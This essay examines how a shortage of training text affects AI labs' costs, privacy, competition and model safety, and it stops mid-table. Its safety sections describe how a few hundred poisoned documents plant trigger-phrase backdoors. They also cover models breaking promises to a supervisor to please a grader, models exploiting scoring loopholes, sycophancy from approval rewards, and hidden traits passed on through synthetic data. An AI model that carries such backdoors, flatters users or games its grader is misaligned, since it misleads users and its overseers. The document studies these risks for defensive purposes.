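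One task can produce a lot of training data. Suppose a tax lawyer spends ten hours on a task at $150 an hour and the platform adds 40%, so the lab pays $2,100. If a model attempts the task 1,000 times and writes 20,000 tokens each time, the lab gets 20 million tokens of practice at about 0.01 cents each, not counting the cost of computing. The lawyer might have written only a few thousand words. Hourly pay for a good task can therefore make sense even when spending the same amount on a few thousand words of ordinary text would not.

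The expert can list only the qualities they can put into words, and the model may learn to satisfy the list without doing the job well. A lab also has to keep commissioning new tasks, because professional rules change and models eventually master the old ones.

### Where labs still need people

Synthetic data can't cover events that happened after the model that generates it was trained, which is one reason labs still pay for news. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas think computing power can replace some human data, but not the variety of real data needed for unusual cases and new fields.

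Taste is difficult because no independent test can show whether a joke is funny or an essay is worth reading. A model can score its own writing, but its scores will reflect preferences it has already learned. Human readers can disagree with the model, and their ratings can show that a style has become tiresome.

Much office work is also hard to imitate, in this case because experienced employees may never have written down what they know, such as which customer needs a phone call or which official rule everyone ignores. A model can invent an office with emails and schedules, but it will leave out habits it has never encountered. Labs will therefore still want workplace records like those Google bought from Spirit, even if they have plenty of ordinary text.

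### Effects on privacy and consent

Synthetic text can reduce the exposure of personal data. To teach a model to explain hospital letters, a lab could train it on generated letters about imaginary patients instead of its users' real letters. But *Synthetic Data Generation Using Large Language Models* (2025) warns that the model generating the text may repeat private or copyrighted passages it has memorised.

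Rewriting people's text protects their privacy less than inventing new text does. Yu and Xiong reward their rewriter for staying faithful to the source, and a faithful rewrite of the hospital letter in the earlier example would keep the brother's age, village and job. A lab that makes several versions also repeats those details in different words, and software that looks for identical passages would miss the repetition. Rewriting also makes deletion harder, because if the woman deletes her chat, the developer can find the rewrites only if it recorded the source of each one.

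Differential privacy, the method behind VaultGemma, offers stronger protection. If a lab trains a generator this way on private records, the guarantee also covers the generator's output and any model trained on that output without other access to the records. But the synthetic records would be less accurate, especially for rare cases.

Labs can also use synthetic data to get around an author's refusal. Suppose a novelist disallows AI crawlers on their site, but an older model has already trained on the novel. A lab can have that model write summaries, character studies and imitations, then train a new model on them without visiting the site. Someone checking the new training set would find neither a copy of the novel nor a record of the author's objection. The new model may also pick up hidden traits from the old one.

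Rewording copyrighted text does not necessarily remove the legal risk. In the Thomson Reuters case, a contractor turned headnotes into training questions, and the court still found infringement. Copyright doesn't protect facts, so a rewrite that keeps only the facts is safer than one that follows the original closely. But the lab must still copy the original to make the rewrite, and whether that copying is fair use remains an open question.

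Synthetic data also makes the people behind the original data harder to identify and consult. *Examining the Expanding Role of Synthetic Data Throughout the AI Development Pipeline* (2025) discusses critics who think synthetic data can ease privacy concerns while making developers less accountable to the people it affects. For example, a novelist could ask a lab whether it had copied her novel, but would find it much harder to learn that the lab had used a model's imitation of it instead.

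### Why a good substitute weakens data owners

Data owners have to compete with a cheap alternative, which is to have a model rewrite existing text. At the computing prices used earlier, the formula of Roberts and colleagues gives about $45,000 for a trillion tokens from a model with 8 billion parameters, or about $11 million from one with 2 trillion. The real cost could be several times higher, because generating text often uses chips less efficiently than training does. By comparison, a trillion tokens would cost $38 billion at HarperCollins' price, or $200 million at the earlier estimate of what a lab short of text should pay for fresh text.

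Rewritten text can lower what a lab will pay for the owner's text even if it isn't as good. In the earlier example, an archive of workplace messages became worth $8 million when the lab's other sources ran out, and the lab bought it at a total expected cost of $7 million, for a gain of $1 million. Suppose the lab could instead get three-quarters of the $8 million benefit by spending $1 million on synthetic data. It would gain $5 million, so it would choose the archive only if the archive's total cost fell below $3 million. Cleaning and legal risk alone come to $5 million, so the lab wouldn't take the archive even for free.

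In that case, the employees keep their privacy, although nobody asked for their consent. The same change hurts authors who want to sell a licence, because the lab can refuse their price and still train.

Rewriting could benefit some owners of high-quality text. *BeyondWeb* found that models trained on rewrites of high-quality pages scored 49.2% on average, compared with 48.6% for rewrites of poor ones. A lab that can reuse one excellent text in many forms may pay more for it, but will have less need to buy a second text on the same subject. The owner therefore has a reason to charge separately for the right to rewrite it.

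## Effects on the safety of models

When a lab replaces ordinary web text with users' chats, rewritten pages or practice tasks, it can change how safely its models behave as well as how capable they are. Researchers have measured several of these changes in experiments, but they didn't test whether a shortage of text makes labs less careful. The link to scarcity is therefore inferred from labs' incentives, and it is more convincing for some effects than for others.

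### Filtering out dangerous knowledge

Before pretraining, a lab can remove text that would help someone make a biological weapon. Training a finished model to refuse dangerous questions usually leaves the knowledge in place, and someone with a copy of the model can often make it accessible again with a few hundred more training steps.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested filtering on models with 6.9 billion parameters and 550 billion tokens of training text. They had another model extract key terms from 24,453 biology documents. Their stricter filter discarded every document that contained at least two of those terms, which removed 8.42% of documents from the main stage of pretraining and 9.36% from a shorter final stage. In a milder version, a small classifier reviewed the suspect documents in the final stage and approved about half, so the filter removed only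 4.96%. The filtering run took 80 chips about a day and a half, which would cost about $6,000 at the $2 per chip-hour used earlier.

The filtered models did no better than guessing on one test of knowledge related to biological threats, and the researchers found no loss on tests of unrelated abilities. They then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models on 305 million tokens about the filtered subject. The models resisted 10,000 steps of this training, more than ten times as many as models with safeguards added after pretraining. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text undid one of those safeguards but didn't restore the filtered knowledge.

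Filtering doesn't help if someone gives the model the missing information. When the researchers put a relevant passage in the prompt, the filtered models could use it to answer questions. The researchers used multiple-choice questions about harmless knowledge that tends to accompany dangerous knowledge, so the results don't show how much a filtered model would help a real attacker.

Filtering is also less effective at preventing bad behaviour than at keeping a model from learning specific facts. Models trained on a smaller amount of toxic text were sometimes easier to trick into giving harmful answers. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a model needs precise information to explain a laboratory method but can be rude or obey a harmful request without it.

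### What a filter costs when text is scarce

A lab can make up for removed text with more passes over the rest, as O'Brien and colleagues did. The formula of Muennighoff and colleagues for repeated text gives a rough cost for losing 8.42%, if the removed documents are of average length and usefulness:

| Passes without the filter | Passes needed with the filter | Extra computing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.09 | Under 0.1% |
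| 4 | 4.4 | 1% |
| 16 | 18.8 | 8% |
| 40 | No number is enough | Cannot make up the loss |

A lab that makes up to four passes over its training text therefore loses little by removing text on this scale. The loss matters only when the lab already repeats its text so often that further passes barely help.

The loss in biology is larger than the average. O'Brien and colleagues chose to remove too much rather than too little, so the filter also discarded harmless biology text that a lab selling its model to biologists may need. Losses also add up across subjects. Five filters of this size that removed different documents would take out 42% of the text and, by the scaling law, raise the data penalty by about 22%.

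Most research on filtering under scarcity concerns quality filters, which discard far more data than safety filters do. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024) studied models that learn from captioned images. A filter that kept about 10% of the collection helped in small training runs but hurt in large ones, where the model saw each remaining example about 32 times. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) found that leaving the data unfiltered can work best for language models when data is scarce. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) studied models that use only some of their parameters for each token. Training once on all the text worked better than repeating strictly filtered text, but a moderate filter would probably work better than either.

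Strict filtering can still be worthwhile. *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (2025) found that repeating a well-filtered web collection many times in training gave better results than using a poorer collection once. Whether strict filtering helps depends on how much the filter removes and how often the lab must repeat the remaining data. These results give labs a reason to loosen their quality filters but no good reason to drop a safety filter that removes 8% of the data, though a careless lab might loosen both.

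More precise filters would reduce the conflict between removing dangerous material and keeping scarce data. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) tests filters that remove individual tokens instead of whole documents, so a lab can keep the harmless parts of a page. The method is inexpensive, works despite some labelling mistakes and was more effective on larger models. The paper warns that this trend might reverse in much larger models, which could learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses.

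A lab can also keep the dangerous text and train the model against predicting it. *DETER* (2026) tested this using medical knowledge as the unwanted subject. Suppressing whole documents made the subject harder to teach back to the model, while suppressing only the medical tokens did less damage to the model's knowledge of biology.

### Poisoned training data

Someone who can add text to a training set can plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular phrase in a prompt. Ordinary tests can miss it because the model behaves normally without that phrase.

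Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and elsewhere found that the success of a poisoning attack depends much more on the number of poisoned documents than on their percentage of the training data (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). Researchers used to assume that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage. In the compute-optimal run described earlier, 0.1% would be 41 billion tokens, or about 24 million documents of the length used in the study.

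"Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples" tested a backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The 72 models trained for the study had 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents in the training data but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

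In a second experiment, Souly and colleagues planted a more dangerous backdoor during post-training, which made a Llama model with 8 billion parameters comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data. In another test, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor. The researchers didn't test models of frontier size or show that a harmful backdoor would survive all of a lab's later safety training.

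The study didn't examine scarcity either, but its main result makes additional sources riskier. If an attacker needed a fixed percentage, a lab could dilute the poison by adding clean text. If 250 documents are enough, the clean text gives little protection, and each new source is another place to hide them. Suppose each source has a 0.5% chance of containing an effective attack. The chance that at least one of n sources does is

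1 − (1 − 0.005)^n

which is about 10% for 20 sources and 63% for 200.

Some sources are also easier to attack than others. Anyone can publish a web page, and anyone with a chatbot account can write messages that the chatbot's developer may train on. Souly and colleagues note that an attacker could also infiltrate the contractors who write examples for post-training, though researchers have studied this less. A bankrupt company's old emails are probably safer, because an attacker would have had to plant text in them before anyone knew that a lab would buy them. A lab that loosens its quality filters to get more text will let in more pages that nobody has checked.

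Repeating text may also help an attacker. If a lab makes four passes over its collection, the model trains on 63 poisoned documents four times each, for 252 exposures. Souly and colleagues used separate documents, so it isn't known whether repeating one poisoned document four times is as effective as using four different ones.

### Flattery and users' approval

Users' ratings cost a lab nothing, but people often like an answer because it agrees with them. Training that rewards approval can teach a model to flatter users and confirm their mistakes, which researchers call sycophancy.

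In April 2025 OpenAI had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, because it validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company finished releasing the update on 25 April and began to reverse it on 28 April. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

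OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, which measure qualities such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this signal and other changes, such as those to the model's memory of past chats, together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

A simple example shows how this can happen. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 for quality and 0.6 for user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval has a weight of w and quality has the rest, the total scores are

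honest: 0.8(1 − w) + 0.6w

flattering: 0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w

Training favours the honest answer when w, the weight of users' ratings, is below 0.4, and the flattering answer when w is above 0.4. A small increase in w can therefore shift training from the honest answer to the flattering one, even if the ratings stay the same.

OpenAI's checks before release had the same weakness as its training. The update did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, partly because that trial measured things like thumbs-up ratings. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and launched the update anyway, a decision it later called "the wrong call". It promised to add such a test and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release.

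The episode is good evidence that user approval can be a dangerous reward, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings, because OpenAI changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment. It also doesn't show that a shortage of expert ratings was to blame. OpenAI said it wanted to incorporate users' feedback better, and a company with unlimited money for experts might want that too.

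Later work explains how training can spread a trait that nobody meant to reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the Price equation, which biologists use to study evolution. In its simplest form, the change in a trait's average is

Δz = Cov(w, z)

Here z is how strongly an answer shows the trait, and w is the factor by which training multiplies that answer's probability. Suppose 20% of a model's answers are flattering. If a round of training multiplies the probability of flattering answers by 1.2 and that of other answers by 0.95, the share of flattering answers rises to 24%.

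In one paper's small simulation, the reward depended only on the quality of an action. A trait that didn't affect the reward still spread when it tended to occur in good actions, and became rarer when it tended to occur in bad ones. It couldn't spread if no action showed it. So even if a lab's raters try to ignore flattery, training can increase it when the answers they prefer tend to be flattering.

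### Hidden traits in synthetic data

Synthetic data can pass on traits of the model that generated it, even when the data never mentions them. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud and colleagues told a teacher model to be obsessed with, for example, cats, and had it continue sequences of random-looking numbers. They then trained a student model on those numbers. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes how the student sometimes picked up the obsession and wrote replies such as "Purrfect!" Cloud and colleagues also showed that a teacher with harmful tendencies could pass them on through numbers.

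The trait generally passed from one model to the other only if both had the same starting model. Cloud and colleagues give a mathematical reason. Let Δ be the difference between the teacher's parameters and the shared starting point, and let J describe how a small change in the parameters changes the outputs for some input. At first, the teacher's and student's outputs differ by about JΔ. A small training step towards the teacher's outputs changes the student's parameters by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is the step size. The overlap between this step and Δ is

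Δᵀ(ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

The overlap can't be negative, so imitating the teacher on any subject tends to move the student's parameters in the teacher's direction. If the two models start from different parameters, J differs between them and this guarantee no longer holds.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* disputes how general the effect is. It attributes the results in open models to LoRA, a form of further training that saves computation by adjusting a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. It couldn't settle the question for OpenAI's models, where the effect was reliable, because OpenAI doesn't publish details of the training method its customers use.

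For a lab short of text, whether the two models share a starting point matters more than how much synthetic data the lab uses. A new model that begins pretraining from fresh random parameters doesn't share a starting point with the older model that rewrote its web pages, so it should be fairly safe from this effect. The risk is greater in post-training, when a lab may train one version of a model on answers from another version of the same model. The lab wouldn't find the trait by reading those answers, but it could check the teacher model for unwanted behaviour first or use a teacher from a different model family.

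### Models that learn to please the grader

In reinforcement learning, a program or model called the grader scores each attempt. The model being trained can learn to do the task well, or it can learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that. The two strategies look the same as long as the grader rewards exactly what the developer wants.

To tell them apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, trained two copies of the same model on invented articles and reports. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded completing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. The researchers, from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety company, then gave both copies tasks that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. They did this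 with versions of OpenAI's o3 from early and late in one reinforcement learning run, before any safety training:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The documents about completion didn't make the late version less honest, since 87% was close to its rate before it saw any of them. The other documents made it keep its promise, even though they also said OpenAI's leadership wanted the task completed. The late version's honesty therefore depended heavily on what it had learned about the grader.

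Harmless preferences in coding style gave a similar result. Over the run, the models increasingly followed the grader's preference over the user's or developer's. Their choices between authorities other than the grader changed much less, so they weren't simply becoming more obedient. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the researchers' summary of the work, describes a user asking a late version of the model for a random odd number. A stray block of text in the prompt mentioned a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

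The results don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released, which had safety training, and they may not apply to every model. The LessWrong post *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reports that the effect did not appear in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The attempt was a course project, but it suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't always produce a reward-seeker.

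In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, Teun van der Weij and colleagues propose a framework that separates the training pressures that make a trait more common. It predicts that, with the same amount of computing, more varied tasks favour strategies that work everywhere. Suppose a lab divides 10,000 training steps equally among ten kinds of task. Training can then reinforce a habit specific to one kind 1,000 times. With 1,000 kinds of task, each specific habit gets only ten steps, but reward-seeking, or working out what the grader rewards, can be useful in all 10,000. *Physics of RL* finds the same pattern in a simple mathematical model, where enough variety lets reward-seeking become dominant even if it is very rare at first.

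Training on more varied tasks is a standard way to stop a model from relying on a shortcut, but it doesn't discourage a model from working out what each grader rewards, which is a problem for safety. A model that does this correctly will score well on the new tasks too.

### Checking practice instead of text

Labs would probably expand reinforcement learning even if they had plenty of text, because it works. The safety consequences of this expansion don't depend on its cause.

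Training a model to imitate people isn't automatically safe, because their writing contains plenty of dishonesty, but a reviewer can look for bad behaviour in the examples before training starts. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts during training, and a reviewer who reads only the task descriptions will miss what the scoring rewards. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* tested models on four kinds of task with hidden loopholes, such as a score that the model could tamper with. The models often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to.

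A lab therefore has to test its graders for loopholes and examine the model's behaviour both during and after training. Højmark and colleagues recommend checking intermediate versions for reward-seeking, because a finished model that recognises a safety test may behave well only to pass it. In July 2026 Apollo Research called for outside organisations to assess frontier labs' training runs as standard practice. Apollo sells evaluation and monitoring services, so it could benefit from such a rule. But its results do support access during training, because testing only the finished o3 couldn't have shown that the tendency had grown during the run.

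### Smaller collections are easier to inspect

Some of the sources that labs turn to in a shortage are safer than the open web. Someone who reads 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year gets through 30 million words, so one person would need about a million years to read the 31 trillion words of the compute-optimal run. Two people could read 10,000 commissioned tasks of 5,000 words each in a year. The lab also knows who wrote each task, so if it finds poison in one, it can remove that contractor's other work.

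Inspection has limits, since no reader would have found the cat obsession in a list of numbers. A lab also benefits from the smaller collection only if it checks it, and a shortage doesn't force it to. If the lab also pretrains on trillions of tokens from the web, a carefully checked set of tasks won't protect it from poisoned data there.

### Anthropic's safety reason for using chats

Anthropic gave safety as one reason for training on consumers' chats. It said the data would make its systems for detecting harmful content more accurate and less likely to flag harmless conversations.

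The reason is plausible, because when misuse is rare, even a good detector can produce far more false alarms than correct flags. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, and a detector catches 90% of those but also flags 1% of harmless ones. In a million conversations, it would catch 90 harmful ones and wrongly flag about 10,000, so fewer than one flag in 100 would be correct. If real chats helped Anthropic cut the false alarm rate to 0.1%, about one flag in 12 would be correct. Invented conversations may not help as much, because whoever writes them might not think of the odd but innocent things that people ask.

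This doesn't show that Anthropic needed so many chats, or needed to keep them for five years. Its announcement gave no figures for how much the data would improve detection. Suppose a service has ten million conversations a day and 1% of its users opt in. If those users chat as much as others, the service would get 100,000 conversations in one day, enough to measure a 1% false alarm rate to within about 0.06 percentage points.

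Harmful examples are harder to collect this way. The same sample would contain only about ten a day, and probably fewer, because people who plan to commit fraud are unlikely to volunteer their chats. But they can also switch training off under an opt-out system. *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025) reports that, even after a user opts out, Anthropic may still process conversations that it flags for safety review. ConductAtlas, a website that summarises companies' policies, reports that the January 2026 version of the policy allows training on them. Anthropic can therefore get examples of suspected misuse whatever the user has chosen. The main training setting adds mostly harmless conversations, and a sample would provide enough of those.

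The best argument for a larger collection is that flagged chats include only what the current detector can recognise. To find new kinds of abuse, Anthropic has to look at conversations it didn't flag, and a small sample of those might not contain any such abuse. It could run new detectors on all chats during the 30 days it normally keeps them and save only the suspicious ones. That would miss abuse that becomes recognisable only after months, but it wouldn't require training Claude on everyone else's conversations.

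An opt-in sample could also be unrepresentative. People who discuss illness, abuse or their sexuality may be less willing to share their chats, and a detector trained on few such conversations may wrongly flag more of them. Anthropic could invite more people from under-represented groups, or pay testers to write realistic examples. It could also offer separate settings for safety work and for improving Claude's capabilities. At present a single setting covers both, so a user who wants to help detect scams must also let Anthropic use the same chats to make Claude better at coding.

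## Which companies gain from scarce data

A shortage of text hurts some companies much more than others. Anthropic can ask millions of Claude users for their chats. A new developer has few users to ask, and it may have neither an archive of its own nor the money to license one.

### Sources of a data advantage

Google has YouTube, Meta has Facebook and Instagram, and Microsoft has GitHub. The owner of a platform can use much of what people upload as free training data and block rivals' crawlers.

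Rich companies can also buy the data they lack. A licence at $50 million a year would add about 7% to the $700 million computing bill of the compute-optimal run described earlier. Magic spent around half a million dollars to match a DeepSeek base model, so the same licence would cost it about 100 times as much as the training. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, who mapped 78 data deals, describe the market as relatively concentrated.

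Companies with popular chatbots collect more corrections from users and more logs of agents at work, which can help them improve their models and attract more users. Labs that copied the web before 2023 also have pages from sites that now block their crawlers. Common Crawl's free archive reduces this advantage by giving labs that started later many of the same pages.

Law also affects which companies gain. Japan has let companies copy most works for data analysis since 2019, while courts in the United States have yet to settle whether such copying is fair use.

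### What Google's crawler can reach

A site that blocks Googlebot loses its search traffic, but Cloudflare's figures show that it loses few readers by blocking other AI crawlers. According to those figures, reported by PPC Land, AI companies' crawlers fetch between 118 and nearly 50,000 pages for each visitor they send back.

Cloudflare, which sells crawler blocking and so has a commercial interest in the issue, claims that Google sees about twice as much of the web as rival AI developers. Under the scaling law, twice as much text would remove a little under a quarter of the remaining data penalty, a useful but not decisive lead. A count of pages also doesn't show how many are worth training on.

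Google-Extended lets publishers refuse AI training without leaving Google Search. These refusals may cancel much of Google's lead in collecting text. In May 2025 Bloomberg reported that, according to a document from the US search case, refusals had removed 80 billion of 160 billion tokens from Google's training data. If they removed half of everything Googlebot collects, the Gemini team would have no more text than a rival that collects half as much. But Eli Collins, a vice-president at Google DeepMind, testified that Google's search division could still train its own AI features on the refused pages.

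Google shows summaries called AI Overviews above its search results. In a randomised study covered by PPC Land, they reduced clicks to publishers' sites by 39.8%. One publisher can't win those clicks back by refusing to let Google summarise its pages, because Google can write the summary from other sites. Publishers might do better if they all refused together, but each would gain by allowing the summaries while its competitors refused.

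Google has also been dismissive of Cloudflare's content signals, which are meant to give sites a finer choice about how their content is used. Asked about them in July 2026, Google's John Mueller replied that, as far as he knew, they had "no effects whatsoever for any crawler or llm". Two months later Google joined Cloudflare's compromise, but through Google's existing training opt-out.

### The competition cases

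In the United States, Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. In September 2025, he let Google keep its Chrome browser but ordered it to share parts of its search index and some data on user behaviour with qualified competitors. He declined to make Google offer publishers an opt-out from AI. Both sides appealed in early 2026. Penske Media, which owns Rolling Stone, sued Google separately in September 2025, alleging that it makes publishers supply content for its AI summaries as a condition of appearing in search.

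The European Union went further on sharing on 16 July 2026, when it ordered Google to share search data and open its Android phone system to rival AI services (Euronews, *EU orders Google to open Android to rival AI services*, 2026). The data goes to eligible search engines and to chatbots that search the web (Southern, *Google Must Share Anonymized Search Data With Rivals*, 2026). These services get daily records for five years at cost-based prices. Google wanted a filter that would have removed more than 90% of unique queries, but did not get it (Rijo, *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries*, 2026). Unusual queries help a rival most because it will rarely have seen them, but they are also the most likely to identify someone.

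A week later, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.7.2026* (2026) found that Google Search illegally favoured Alphabet's own services, such as flight and hotel search. The fine was €460 million, or 0.13% of Alphabet's turnover, and the decision doesn't cover AI Overviews, as Rijo (2026) notes in *Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision*.

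The EU opened an investigation in December 2025 that covers Google's AI Overviews. *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the five groups have since added evidence from the feature's launch in France. The maximum fine is 10% of global revenue, or about €35 billion.

In June 2026, UK regulators ordered Google to let publishers restrict the use of their content, and Google announced an opt-out from its AI search features (The Express Tribune, *EU antitrust regulators quiz publishers on Google's AI search opt-out*, 2026). The European Commission then sent publishers a questionnaire asking whether that opt-out is enough, with answers due by 28 August (Stanciuc, *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google’s AI opt-out is any use*, 2026).

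An opt-out would narrow the advantage Google gets from its crawler, and the sharing orders would narrow the advantage it gets from its users. A fine would not narrow either advantage unless Google changed its conduct.

### Why companies share too little

The economists Jones and Tonetti (2020), in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data*, present a general model of why companies hoard data. Data is nonrival, which means that any number of companies can use the same record at once. In the model, a firm's output Y depends on its workforce L and its data D:

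Y = D^η × L

D = [αx + (1 − α)x̃N] × Y

Each sale produces one piece of data, so Y is also the amount of data the firm's customers generate. The firm uses a share x of that data, and a share x̃ of the data from the N firms in the economy. The constant α is the weight on the firm's own data, and η measures how much data matters to production. Sharing is worth more when there are more firms, because N multiplies the shared data.

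A firm that owns its data uses all of it, since its customers bear the loss of privacy. It sells little to other firms, because a competitor that learns enough from the data may replace it. In the main example, a firm that sells a share x̃ of its data has a 0.2x̃² chance of being replaced each year, so selling everything would carry a 20% risk. People who own their data care about their privacy but not about which firm survives, so they sell some of their data to every firm.

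The 2019 working paper by Jones and Tonetti gives these results:

| Who controls the data | Share the firm itself uses | Share other firms use | Welfare, compared with the best outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A planner who wants the best outcome | 56% | 56% | 100% |
| Consumers | 49% | 49% | 99.5% |
| Firms | 100% | 13% | 92.5% |
| Firms, with sales banned | 100% | 0% | 39.6% |

In a column about the research, Jones and Tonetti use Tesla as an example. Buyers give Tesla exclusive rights to their driving data in exchange for a lower price. If buyers could also sell that data to other carmakers, more companies could build safer cars. Tesla would charge more, but drivers could make up the difference by selling their data.

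Jones and Tonetti warn that the figures are illustrations, not a calibration to the US economy. They assume that all data is equally useful to all firms, that people don't buy more from a company that respects their privacy, and that people can't promise to sell their data to only one firm. If people could make that promise, a company might buy exclusive rights, and it would matter much less who owned the data at first.

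The large effect of a ban on data sales depends on the number of firms. In the example, about 100,000 firms all learn from one another, and sharing data roughly doubles output. With ten firms of the same size, closer to the number of frontier labs, the same formulas give a gain of about 12%.

A more basic objection is that one person's data reveals things about others. In the earlier example of the two sisters, each sold too cheaply because the other's data had already exposed her. Jones and Tonetti's model leaves out this effect, so it overstates how well individual ownership protects privacy. The Center for Growth and Opportunity argues that their conclusions depend on how they define data and rivalry. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas add that data can lose value through use. Once a test's questions leak into training sets, for example, the test is worth less to everyone.

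Individuals also have little to sell. ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users wrote about 47 trillion tokens a year by the earlier estimate, or 67,000 each. At 0.02 cents per token, the estimate of what a lab short of text should pay, the average user's chats are worth about $13 a year. Because data is nonrival, a user could sell the same chats to five labs for $65, but many people wouldn't read a contract for that.

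### Training on a rival's answers

A lab that lacks data can copy some of what a competitor learned from its data. In distillation, a developer sends questions to a strong model and trains its own model on the answers. Labs routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but distilling a competitor's model is disputed when the competitor's terms forbid it.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In a later letter to US lawmakers, reported by Lawfare, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of using more than 25,000 other fraudulent accounts. By September, Anthropic had named seven China-based labs, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation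 Attacks* (2026).

| Company accused | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million |
| Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June 2026 | 28.8 million |
| Alibaba, one operation in the September disclosure | 151 million |

If an average answer has 2,000 tokens, even 151 million exchanges yield only about 300 billion tokens, less than 1% of the text in the compute-optimal run. Distillation therefore replaces very little web text, but it is a much better substitute for the expensive human work in post-training. At $25 per million tokens, a 2,000-token answer from a model costs 5 cents, while an expert who spends half an hour writing one might charge $50. Anthropic says DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers, a job for which a lab would otherwise pay people or train a separate model.

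A model's reasoning, the working it produces before it answers, may be the most valuable thing to copy. OpenAI hides this reasoning and shows users a summary. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an operation, which began in early July 2026, to extract the hidden reasoning. The company linked the operation to Moonshot (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*) but offered no hard evidence for the link (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*).

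OpenAI set out its defences in November in *Combatting adversarial distillation*. 凤凰网's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026) reports that the company bans thousands, sometimes tens of thousands, of linked accounts a week. It also describes an experiment in which OpenAI trained some copies of a model on a stronger model's full reasoning and others on only its summaries and answers. The copies that saw the full reasoning generally did better on cybersecurity tests, so hiding it should make distillation less effective.

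In a joint advisory of September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI back the accusations, naming six companies and calling distillation the core of their development strategy. But EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that none of the disclosures measures how much distillation contributes to China's AI sector as a whole. The accusers also stand to gain from export controls, which would hold back their competitors. Anthropic says distillation strengthens the case for export controls on chips, and OpenAI has asked Congress for tighter controls. Martindale's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that China has threatened countermeasures if the US tries to constrain its models.

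Distillation raises privacy and safety problems. ClawBeat reports that some labs bought transcripts of users' conversations from resellers, and Martindale thinks such purchases are harder to stop than direct attacks. Someone who uses Claude through a reseller may never learn that a third company has trained on their chats. Anthropic warns that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, which is plausible because a developer that wants capabilities can leave refusals out of its training data.

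Critics can reply that Anthropic and OpenAI also trained on other people's work without permission. If it is fair to learn from a novelist's published work, it is hard to see why learning from a chatbot's answers is theft. Fortune's (2026) report on Anthropic's accusation raised the question of where standard industry practice begins. Many publishers also had terms that forbade copying, and Anthropic paid $1.5 billion over pirated books. The labs can answer that using fake accounts and stolen credit cards is fraud, whether or not the training is fair. But US copyright protects only human authorship, so a model's answers may have no copyright, and the labs have to rely mainly on their contracts.

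### Two labs that would both prefer restraint

Competition can make labs collect data they would rather not collect. Suppose two equal labs, A and B, each decide whether to train on users' private conversations by default. Each earns $100 million if neither does. If only one does, it builds a better model and takes $30 million of business from the other.

Collecting also brings legal and reputational costs. A lab that collects alone stands out to regulators and reporters, and this costs it $40 million. If both collect, the practice looks normal and costs each $20 million. Their profits, in millions of dollars, are:

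| | B holds back | B collects |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A 100, B 100 | A 70, B 90 |
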